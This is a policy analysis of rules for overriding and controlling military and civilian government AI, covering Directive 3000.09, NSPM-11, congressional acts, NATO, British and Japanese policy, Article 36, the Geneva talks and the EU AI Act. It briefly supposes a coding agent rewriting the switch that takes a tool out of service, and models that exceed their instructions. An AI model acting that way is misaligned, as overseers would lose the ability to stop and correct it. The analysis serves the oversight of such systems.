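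This distinction largely decides how much scrutiny a weapon receives, and it assumes that the operator really chooses the targets. Suppose a missile system proposes targets and its operator accepts them with a click. The system counts as semi-autonomous because she keeps control over the selection, so it doesn't need the senior review that most autonomous weapons need. But if she accepts 99 of every 100 proposals after a glance, it may behave much like an autonomous weapon. The directive classifies weapons by their intended operation and does not explicitly require anyone to measure how often operators reject a wrong proposal, which is a serious omission given the evidence on automation bias.

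The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover the imagery tool on its own. If the Department built the tool into a missile system to cue targets for the operator, the directive would cover the combined system.

### Why human judgement is not manual control

The directive's central rule is that a weapon must be designed to let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This does not require a person to approve every shot, because the directive also defines a weapon that engages targets without further operator input and sets out how officials may approve one.

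The judgement can come before the strike. Suppose a commander launches a drone that searches a ten-kilometre square of desert for radar vehicles and attacks any that it finds within 30 minutes. He knows that only the enemy operates radars there. He has judged the target, the place, the time and the risk to civilians, although nobody will approve the strike itself. His judgement would be much worse if he launched the same drone over a busy port, where civilian ships also carry radar. Whether the level of judgement is appropriate therefore depends on how the weapon is used as well as how it is designed.

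Manual control does not guarantee judgement either. In 2003, Patriot crews had a minute to decide whether to fire and little reason to doubt their screens. Still, the directive has no test for what is "appropriate", so the officials who review a weapon must decide case by case. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns that autonomous weapons raise.

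The Department's stated practice is stricter than its rule. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was answering questions about a new targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that future warfare may require completely autonomous ones. The directive already allows such weapons, subject to review, so the Department could abandon the practice the official described without amending the directive.

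### Stopping an engagement

Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within time, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". For example, when the desert drone's 30 minutes run out, it must break off or receive new instructions from its operator. If the enemy has jammed its radio link, it can only break off.

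This policy amounts to a runtime assurance requirement, and it has the same limitation. A clock and a navigation unit can detect when the drone has run out of time or left its permitted area, but they can't identify the vehicle below as an ambulance with an unusual aerial.

The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to let a person stop it in flight. Only an "operator-supervised" weapon must, by definition, let operators intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", a timing condition with no numerical limit. Other autonomous weapons can meet the termination rule by stopping themselves. Every interface must give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions, but the directive does not specify that these procedures must still work after launch. The directive also repeats the 2020 principle on disengaging and deactivating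 systems and, like the principle, does not specify who must be able to do this.

### What operators must understand

The military departments must set up training, tactics and doctrine that teach a weapon's operators and commanders the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of its autonomy in realistic conditions. These include conditions an adversary creates, such as jamming or decoys. The departments must also certify that operators have trained on the system.

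An operator can learn a weapon's capabilities and limitations from error rates and a clear operating envelope, even if its reasoning is opaque. It is harder to learn how the weapon functions. The interface must provide "transparent feedback on system status", but status is different from the reasons for the weapon's outputs. For example, a display could correctly show that a weapon is fully fuelled, has a working sensor and is tracking a target, even though its classifier has mistaken a tractor for a launcher.

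Another provision calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It asks only for "appropriate" technologies of this kind and scales the demand to the consequences of an unintended engagement. Without those qualifications, it would keep most deep learning out of weapons. A programme office could probably satisfy it with good records of the training data, the tests and the known failures. An operator could take a course on all of this and still trust the weapon when she shouldn't. A better check would be to give her realistic cases, some of them outside the operating envelope, and count how often she declines to use the weapon.

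### Testing and retesting

Weapons must undergo realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears when parts of a system interact. The duty applies whichever acquisition route a programme takes. The directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes put into operational use, so a service cannot avoid the fielding rules by calling such a weapon experimental.

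The directive sets no numerical threshold for acceptable failures. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and reasonably adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. Under this definition, a supplier and a programme office could agree on almost any figure. The Department of Defense has assigned its research and engineering office to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but for now a programme office that wants a figure has to write one into its own requirements.

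The rules on changes are more exact. After a weapon's initial operational testing, testers must check that changes have not degraded its critical safety features and look for new operating states, meaning conditions or modes the system could not enter before. Each new state needs its own testing, as the Department's test director decides. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the environment that call for more tests. For example, if an enemy starts covering its vehicles with a new kind of netting, a weapon may need testing again even though its software has not changed.

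Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data to correct bad behaviour. This adds a slow form of override, in which engineers replace the faulty behaviour instead of stopping one engagement. It creates a trade-off with the other duties, because any quick correction might introduce new faults.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The officials must verify several points before they give approval.

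| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design includes the capabilities that people need to exercise it | The system, interface, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Limits on engagements | The weapon will stop or ask for input if it cannot stay within them | No separate check |
| Operators' understanding | No separate check | Operators and commanders have and use adequate training and doctrine |
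| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate check | A regime is in place to catch changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The list of requirements for fielding a weapon omits the termination rule. The general duty to test still covers that rule, but officials who worked only from the list could approve a finished weapon without seeing a trial in which it broke off an engagement. Officials would be wise to ask for such a trial.

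Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles and target equipment, not people. So are autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption covers defence against attacks that are massed or leave very little time to respond. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably qualify. There are good reasons to exempt such defensive weapons, since they must react quickly to be useful and their operators can at least try to stop them. But the Patriot errors of 2003 occurred in this kind of work. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on judgement, testing and training, but officials outside the programme do not have to review them. The Department's acquisition guidance must require programmes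 to document why a weapon qualifies, before development and again before fielding.

A weapon that officials have approved needs another review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures are large enough to take it outside that approval. This rule is hard to apply to a learned model. Engineers retrained the X-62A's agents every day. Reviews could not keep up if every new version counted as substantially different, but without any further review, the agent in flight could eventually have little in common with the one officials approved. A programme office could ask officials to approve a set of limits that a separate monitor enforces and the tests that each new version must pass, rather than one fixed version of the model.

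The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though the directive does not define urgency. The waiver does not remove the duties to test the weapon and to design it for human judgement, which come from other provisions. Outsiders have few ways to check how any of this works. A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not discuss how the process applied to any particular weapon.

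### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

By contrast, the Department's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 holds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means, roughly, how well a system's behaviour matches what its users and designers intend. The memorandum also sets out the Department's aim of becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back", as quoted by KJZZ.

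There is a real argument for this, because delay can also do harm. If a better missile defence arrives a year late, people may die in attacks it would have stopped, and no accident report will include their deaths. A department that examines only the harm its systems cause will be too cautious about systems that prevent harm.

As a general rule, however, the claim is much too broad. The comparison depends on how imperfect the alignment is and on whether the tool drafts supply orders or selects targets. The time saved also has to be useful. Saving a month on the imagery tool does little good if analysts then spend three months learning by accident that it fails in snow. The memorandum did not repeal Directive 3000.09, so a weapon that needed senior review before the memorandum still needs it.

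If anything, accepting imperfect alignment strengthens the case for an override. A buyer who knowingly accepts a model that sometimes exceeds its instructions urgently needs a stop function, which would be of little use if the model were certain to behave as intended. The buyer must also be able to tell when to use it, and cutting the time for testing makes that harder.

### NSPM-11's four adjectives

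The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by the President in June, requires the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates in accordance with law and policy. The memorandum defines all four terms. The standard isn't limited to weapons, so it covers the imagery tool.

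| Term | Definition, in brief | What it could mean for the imagery tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It finds vehicles at the agreed rate in summer pictures of desert |
| Robust | Keeps a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions | It still finds some vehicles in snow |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Engineers can make it miss fewer vehicles, at the price of more false flags |
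| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action | The supervisor can see its error rates, withdraw wrong flags and take it out of the queue |

The definition of "controllable" improves on the 2020 principle of governability in two ways. It requires people to monitor outcomes as well as the running system, and "corrective action" can include recalling a wrong flag after the tool has been switched off. But it sets no time limit and does not specify who must be able to monitor and correct the system. The memorandum separately limits suppliers' power to disable or change a system, which is part of the dispute over who should control what the government buys.

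Buyers need to specify robustness carefully because the definition requires "a level of performance" without setting the level. A tool that keeps running outside its envelope can also be more dangerous than one that stops. If the imagery tool finds only half the vehicles in snow but displays its results as usual, analysts may rely on it, whereas they will search the images themselves if it stops. The buyer has to decide which behaviour it wants in each condition.

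None of the four terms requires anyone to understand the system. Steerability comes closest because it concerns internal behaviour, but engineers can steer a neural network by training it further and testing its outputs, without knowing what has changed inside. The White House ordered a training curriculum on how to use AI and its capabilities and limitations. This should help operators in general but is unlikely to teach them the faults of a particular tool.

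NSPM-11 also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had issued in October 2024, and its guidance, which had prohibited certain uses of AI and set minimum risk practices for others. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the new memorandum as reversing multiple Biden-era oversight requirements. The President ordered a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days and called for standard TEVV methods within 120 days, a deadline that passed on 3 October 2026. Those methods matter more to a buyer than the adjectives because they could supply the missing measurements, though agencies may keep some of the methods classified.

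### The overdue question of the update

The same memorandum gave the Department 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The 2023 text was the first major update in more than ten years, according to Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

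It is unclear whether the Department met the deadline. By early December 2026 there was no clear public sign of a new text, and the Department had not publicly acknowledged a delay. It may have finished the update without announcing it, as the military did with its targeting doctrine. A programme office that has not seen a newer version can only work to the 2023 one and ask whether it has been replaced.

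The President's order left room for the rules to become stricter or looser. It requires the update to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and to be consistent with a policy that demands both faster adoption and rigorous testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. A comparison of any new text with the old one could start with those three points.

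The definitions may need attention too. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a modest revision. CSIS goes further and proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Suppose the imagery tool finds vehicles, a language model ranks them, and an operator approves the top few for a missile strike. The missile is semi-autonomous, but if the two software tools are bought separately, their buyers may regard them as outside the directive, even though together the tools may have made nearly every important choice. Reviewing the whole chain would reveal this, but officials would have to decide where a chain that includes satellites, databases and email begins.

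### What Congress has added

Congress sets policy for the Department through an annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for fiscal year 2026 contains four sections that concern governability. The Department cannot waive these sections, although it can waive a review under its own directive.

Section 1533 requires a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. The framework could cover much more than weapons, but the duty to assess depends on the act's definition of a major system, and a tool too small to meet that definition can still do great harm. For example, one brigade might buy a vehicle detector from its own budget, and other units might come to rely on its flags. The detector would then be more important, but there would be no new purchase to prompt an assessment. The Department will also buy and field many models before the framework exists. Programme offices could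 reasonably do their own assessments until then, and also assess tools that fall below the definition.

Section 1513 covers security terms for contractors that supply AI. Security supports override, because an intruder who can alter a model or its monitor can also defeat the override. But security cannot replace override, since even a perfectly secure imagery tool may have no way to withdraw a wrong flag. Section 1535 sets up a steering committee to prepare for more advanced AI. The committee may shape later rules, but the section gives the buyer of a particular system nothing to enforce.

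Section 1061 requires the Department to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The Deputy Secretary can still grant a waiver, but has to expect questions about it. This is a useful check because the main condition for a waiver, urgent need, is undefined. The requirement does not cover weapons exempt from senior review, which may well outnumber those that receive waivers.

The House and Senate bills for fiscal year 2027 approach autonomous systems differently. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the House committee's version would create a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Department, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Incident reports could help with the detection step of an override. If one unit reported that a vehicle detector failed in snow, others using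 the same model could learn of it before winter.

The Senate committee paid more attention to autonomous weapons specifically and approved rules on them, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) indicates. The committee's bill would also authorise a separate combatant command for autonomous systems and require a department-wide system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid, imposing many reporting requirements and limiting officials' travel until they meet them.

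Neither text appears to have become law by early December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, and that the House passed its bill on 22 July. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* cast doubt on whether the bill would support the new command.

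The Department is going ahead with the command anyway. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing authorities if legislation doesn't pass. The milestones Vincent lists include talks on acquisition powers and guidance to the forces. They do not include an update to Directive 3000.09, although the command would presumably be among the directive's heaviest users.

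### A duty that an inspector can check

The Department's instruction on using AI to write software leaves less open to interpretation than the word "controllable" does. The Department's chief information officer signed it on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified input. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for security or safety.

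Suppose a coding agent, while cleaning up the queue software, rewrites the switch that takes the imagery tool out of service. That switch is plausibly safety-critical, so someone has to approve the change. An inspector can ask for the approval, the approver's name and the date, but would find it much harder to check whether the tool is steerable.

Teams must also record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. This record goes into a package of evidence about the software, much as a list of components would. If a supplier later discovers that one version of its model writes faulty access checks, the Department can use the records to find the programs written with that version instead of searching all of its code.

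The instruction holds developers fully accountable for AI-generated code and requires the same or similar review and security testing as for human-written code. Reviewers can still miss faults. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed most of the silent defects in an agent's code, although they could read all of it. Approval of a change to the off switch shows that somebody accepted responsibility for the change. To learn whether the switch still works, the Department has to use it to take the tool out of the queue and measure how long that takes.

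## What do other militaries and international law require?

Outside the United States, the only binding treaty duty that clearly applies to a military's purchase of AI is a general duty from 1977 to check that new weapons are lawful. It does not mention AI. Most of what governments have since written about stopping or understanding military AI is either a political commitment between states or a ministry's instruction to its own staff. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems.

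| Instrument | Legal force | What it has on buying |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles, 2021 | Political commitment by members | No mention of procurement |
| UK directive JSP 936, 2024 | Compulsory for defence ministry staff | A chapter on suppliers |
| Japan's guideline, 2025 | Defence ministry policy, not legislation | Reviews during research and development |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Binding on states that have joined | Names "acquisition" as a trigger |
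| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not binding | Covers development, deployment and use |
| REAIM summit documents, 2023 to 2026 | Not binding | No duties for buyers |
| Geneva text on autonomous weapons, September 2026 | Not binding | Negotiators removed references to design and development |

### NATO's commitment

NATO's 2021 AI strategy describes governability much as the United States does. It requires AI applications to allow for appropriate human-machine interaction, for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system behaves in unintended ways.

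NATO's reference to human-machine interaction improves on the American text, because a stop control that the analyst cannot find or understand would arguably not satisfy it. The words "such as" let a buyer count other useful steps, such as recalling wrong flags or restricting the imagery tool to pictures of desert, but they also let a supplier offer something weaker than a stop. Neither principle specifies who must be able to act or how quickly.

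Members commit to applying the principles to AI that they develop and consider for deployment, which would include a tool bought from a company. But the strategy is not a treaty and sets no penalty for ignoring the principles. It calls them a baseline and leaves existing obligations unchanged. Each member has to write the principles into its own rules and contracts before they bind a supplier.

NATO has tried to make the principles easier to check. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work in February 2023 on a certification standard due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The UK still described the standard as under development in November 2024. Under the alliance's revised AI strategy, Allied test facilities need to be able to determine whether an application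 can be used safely and in line with the principles. NATO (2026) again listed responsible use and the "timely implementation of agreed standards" among its priorities. Without a common standard, two members could both call the imagery tool governable but mean different things. A common standard would probably help smaller members most, since few can afford their own laboratories.

### The British directive

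The UK Ministry of Defence has five AI principles, none of which is called governability. One of them, "understanding", requires relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs to an appropriate degree, and requires designers to build in ways to make this possible. The ministry's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, turns the principles into duties for project teams. It does not cover low-risk uses of ordinary office software, but it does cover image-recognition software for surveillance, so it would apply to the imagery tool.

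JSP 936 accepts that it may be impossible to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. It argues that the important thing is how well the system performs, which people can judge through testing. This is a sensible position for a buyer of opaque systems, but the quality of the tests then limits how well people can understand the system.

For the imagery tool, a British project team would have to:

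- identify everyone who deals with the tool and work out what each group needs to understand
- define the operating envelope, which the directive calls the operational design domain, and demonstrate that the tool behaves safely outside it
- state, for each context of use, where people exercise control and who is accountable
- assess the ethical risks at the start, and again whenever a material change alters the overall risk
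- test both old and new behaviour after every update
- monitor the tool's performance and the conditions in which it works.

The directive also requires staff to take a system in operation out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it. However, it does not expressly require a stop control or set a time limit for using one. A team could accept this duty and discover during an incident that only the supplier can take the system out of use.

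The project's ethical risk rating determines who signs off. The part of the ministry that runs the project, such as one of the armed services, can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body such as the Investments Approvals Committee. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

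These ratings use residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. Suppose a team rates the imagery tool as a major risk if it sends flags straight to commanders, but a moderate one if an analyst checks them first. Adding the analyst lowers the level of approval required, even if nobody has measured how many wrong flags analysts catch. This is a form of the problem Green identified, where human oversight makes a tool easier to approve without making it much safer. A careful team would lower the rating only for controls it has tested.

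Each main part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have appropriate assurance. Its executive board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a tool moves from its developers to an operational unit, the receiving unit's officer must understand and accept the risk. This should make it easier to trace responsibility if something goes wrong.

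JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice. Even the compulsory requirements allow some flexibility. The cover note describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were still in development, and it tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

The directive binds the ministry's staff, so it affects suppliers only through what those staff require of them. Teams must have the same confidence in AI they buy as in AI made within the ministry. They must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence and justify any third-party software they use. The origin of all training and test data must be on record. But the directive says only that contracts "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models. A team could therefore meet its mandatory requirements for dealing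 with suppliers and still have no right to retrain the imagery tool for snow.

Suppliers also have a practitioner's handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre. The law firm Burges Salmon calls the handbook an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence about it. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the detailed guidance, is not public.

### Japan's review during development

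Japan deals with the question earlier, while engineers can still change the design cheaply. In June 2025 its defence minister announced a guideline on using AI responsibly when researching and developing defence equipment (Japan Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). The guideline sets out a three-stage review.

1. Officials classify the equipment as high-risk or low-risk. Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'* reports that high-risk equipment is equipment in which AI can identify a target and attack it immediately, while low-risk equipment involves human judgement in the attack.
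2. High-risk equipment goes through a legal and policy review, which checks whether it complies with domestic and international law and whether it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. If it does, research and development cannot go ahead.
3. A technical review then examines its safety and whether people can control it.

This is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon. But the classification shares a weakness with the American one, because it depends on whether a person takes part in the attack, not on how well that person can judge.

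Japan's Ministry of Defense (2025) says one aim of the guideline is to make the ministry's decisions more predictable for its research partners. A company can learn that a design is unacceptable before spending years on it. One drawback is that the procedure is built around research and development, while much AI arrives as a finished product and then keeps changing. If the ministry bought the imagery tool off the shelf, it would need to run equivalent checks at purchase and after each significant update.

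### Article 36 and the review of new weapons

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets rules for international armed conflicts. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether using it "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. The duty expressly covers buying a weapon as well as developing one.

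More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including the United Kingdom and Japan, but the United States, Israel and India have not. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, including under Directive 3000.09. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law, which binds states without a treaty, also requires weapons reviews. The Protocol sets no procedure for a review and does not require states to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was.

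In its 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advised that a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review before signing the contract and cannot rely solely on the view of the seller or another state. For an AI weapon, the buyer's lawyers therefore need test evidence while the supplier is still competing for the contract and has a reason to provide it.

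Article 36 does not require a weapon to be governable, so a weapon with no off switch could pass review if its expected use were lawful. The ability to override a weapon can still affect the result, because an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This is much harder with a weapon that nobody can recall.

The treaty doesn't define "new", so it's unclear when software that changes every month needs another review. The ICRC's guide counts an existing weapon as new if a modification alters its function, but a model update can leave the function alone and still change what the weapon hits. Suppose testers show a drone's classifier 10,000 pictures, 200 of them of ambulances. The old version makes 600 mistakes, including two ambulances labelled as military lorries. The new version makes 400 mistakes, but 12 of them are ambulances.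 Its overall error rate has fallen from 6% to 4%, while its error rate on ambulances has risen from 1% to 6%. A lawyer would want to see this update even though an engineer might call it an improvement. A workable rule is to repeat the review whenever an update could change a fact on which the earlier approval relied. The reviewers would have to list those facts when they approve the weapon, and testers could then check them after each update.

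It is also unclear whether Article 36 covers decision-support tools, such as a program that ranks possible targets for a commander. These tools may do more than the missile to determine who is attacked, which is a reason to cover them. But armies also choose targets with maps, binoculars and weather forecasts, and nobody thinks a lawyer must review those as weapons. The test should probably be the tool's normal role in an attack. If commanders usually act on its output with little independent checking, it has become part of how the force fights, and a state should review it as a means or method of warfare. Under this test, the imagery tool would not need review while analysts check every flag against other sources, but it could need review later if they stopped checking, even if its code stayed the same.

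The hardest problem is reviewing a system whose behaviour is known only from tests. A reviewer can predict the effects of an ordinary shell from measurements of its accuracy and blast, combined with well-understood physics. No comparable theory predicts what a neural network will do in a place where it has not been tested. The ICRC has warned that difficulty predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports. More testing helps, but even a long run of faultless tests cannot rule out some mistaken attacks on protected vehicles, and the law does not specify an acceptable rate.

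The words "in some or all circumstances" partly solve this problem. A reviewer can approve a weapon for the conditions in which its tests are good evidence, such as open desert with no civilian traffic, and refuse approval for others. The legal approval then has an operating envelope too. But these limits protect civilians only if the people who launch the weapon are told about them and, where possible, a monitor enforces them.

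### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Under the Political Declaration, which the United States launched in February 2023, states should adopt appropriate safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". Because the ability to respond is only an example of a safeguard, and deactivation only an example of a response, a state could endorse the declaration and still buy a weapon that no operator can switch off, provided that it regarded some other safeguard as appropriate.

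The declaration is more specific about updates. It says that if a system keeps learning or changing, states should ensure that its critical safety features have not degraded, for example by monitoring the system. A buyer could quite easily turn this into a contract term that lists those features and requires their tests to be repeated after each update.

The declaration was launched at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a *Blueprint for Action* at the second summit in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the closing document, and the United States and China did not. None of the summit documents is binding. The Dutch government also launched an expert commission, GC REAIM,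 at the first summit. Its report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), gives governments strategic guidance on the risks, opportunities and governance of military AI.

Goussac and Boulanin point out that discussions of responsible military AI have focused on how it is used. They recommend making procurement an explicit part of international talks, because states adapting their buying procedures are each working through the same basic questions alone. Cooperation on procurement may be easier to achieve than agreement on weapons. Two governments that disagree about a treaty could still share a test method or a list of questions for suppliers.

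### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, but states disagree over whether these weapons need rules of their own.

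In March 2026 the draft text proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. The expert group agreed on a non-binding text on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), that text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But negotiators removed references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

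Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to emphasise what the text lost. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says Washington sought flexibility on points that included human judgement, which gives some support to Human Rights Watch's account. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that the text had not been published when the session ended, which made the competing descriptions hard to check.

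If Human Rights Watch is right, the deletions matter a great deal to buyers. A commander can choose when and where to launch a weapon, but he cannot make an unpredictable weapon predictable. Designers and buyers largely determine how predictable it is before he receives it. A rule on human control that leaves out design therefore puts most of the burden on the person with the least power to change the system.

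The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. National rules can be more detailed, and Directive 3000.09 covers testing and retesting in more detail than 128 states are likely to agree on. But national rules bind only the country that wrote them, and that country can change them at any time.

The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee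 had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. The General Assembly does not need consensus, and some countries may pursue a treaty outside the convention if the talks stall. A ministry that signs a ten-year contract for an autonomous weapon in 2027 should therefore plan for the possibility that the law will change while the weapon is in service.

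## What must civilian public buyers require?

A civilian agency that uses AI to make decisions about people must be able to undo those decisions as well as switch the system off. If a benefits agency turns off its fraud-scoring system, the payments it has already stopped remain stopped. In civilian administration, override therefore usually means reviewing a decision, correcting it, or hearing an appeal from the person affected. European, American and Canadian rules all require some of these measures. Courts in Houston, The Hague and Luxembourg have also ruled on opaque systems whose results people could not challenge.

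### Review, correction and appeal

Before the agency acts on a flagged claim, a caseworker reviews it and can reject the flag, though experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors. If the agency later learns that it matched the claimant with someone else's payroll record, it corrects the record and decides again. The claimant can also appeal the decision to someone who did not make it.

Appeals are a poor way to detect errors. The fraud score wrongly flags 490 honest claims in every 10,000. If the agency stops payment on all of them, one in ten of these claimants appeals, and four in five appeals succeed, appeals would correct only about 39 of the 490 errors. An agency that judged the score's accuracy by the number of successful appeals would therefore greatly overestimate it.

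The timing condition for an override also applies to appeals, though over weeks rather than seconds. If a claimant's rent is due in four weeks and her appeal takes twelve, she can lose her home before she wins. The agency can postpone the harm by continuing to pay her until it has decided the appeal. It will pay some fraudulent claims as a result and may never recover the money.

A successful appeal corrects only one case. If a fault in the model caused the error, the agency has to find everyone else it affected. The agency needs the inputs, score and model version for every past claim to do this, and often only the supplier holds them.

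### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides most duties between a system's provider, usually the supplier, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A benefit-fraud score would most likely count as high-risk. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare a file for a caseworker, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

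The Act excludes systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the defence ministry lent its imagery tool to a planning authority to look for illegal buildings, the tool would lose the exclusion for that use because it is civilian. The tool would be high-risk only if the new use appeared on the Act's list.

**Article 13** covers what the provider must tell the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions. These have to give:

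- the intended purpose, and the accuracy that the provider measured
- the known circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
- the human oversight measures, including any that help people to interpret the output
- changes that the provider has planned in advance
- how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

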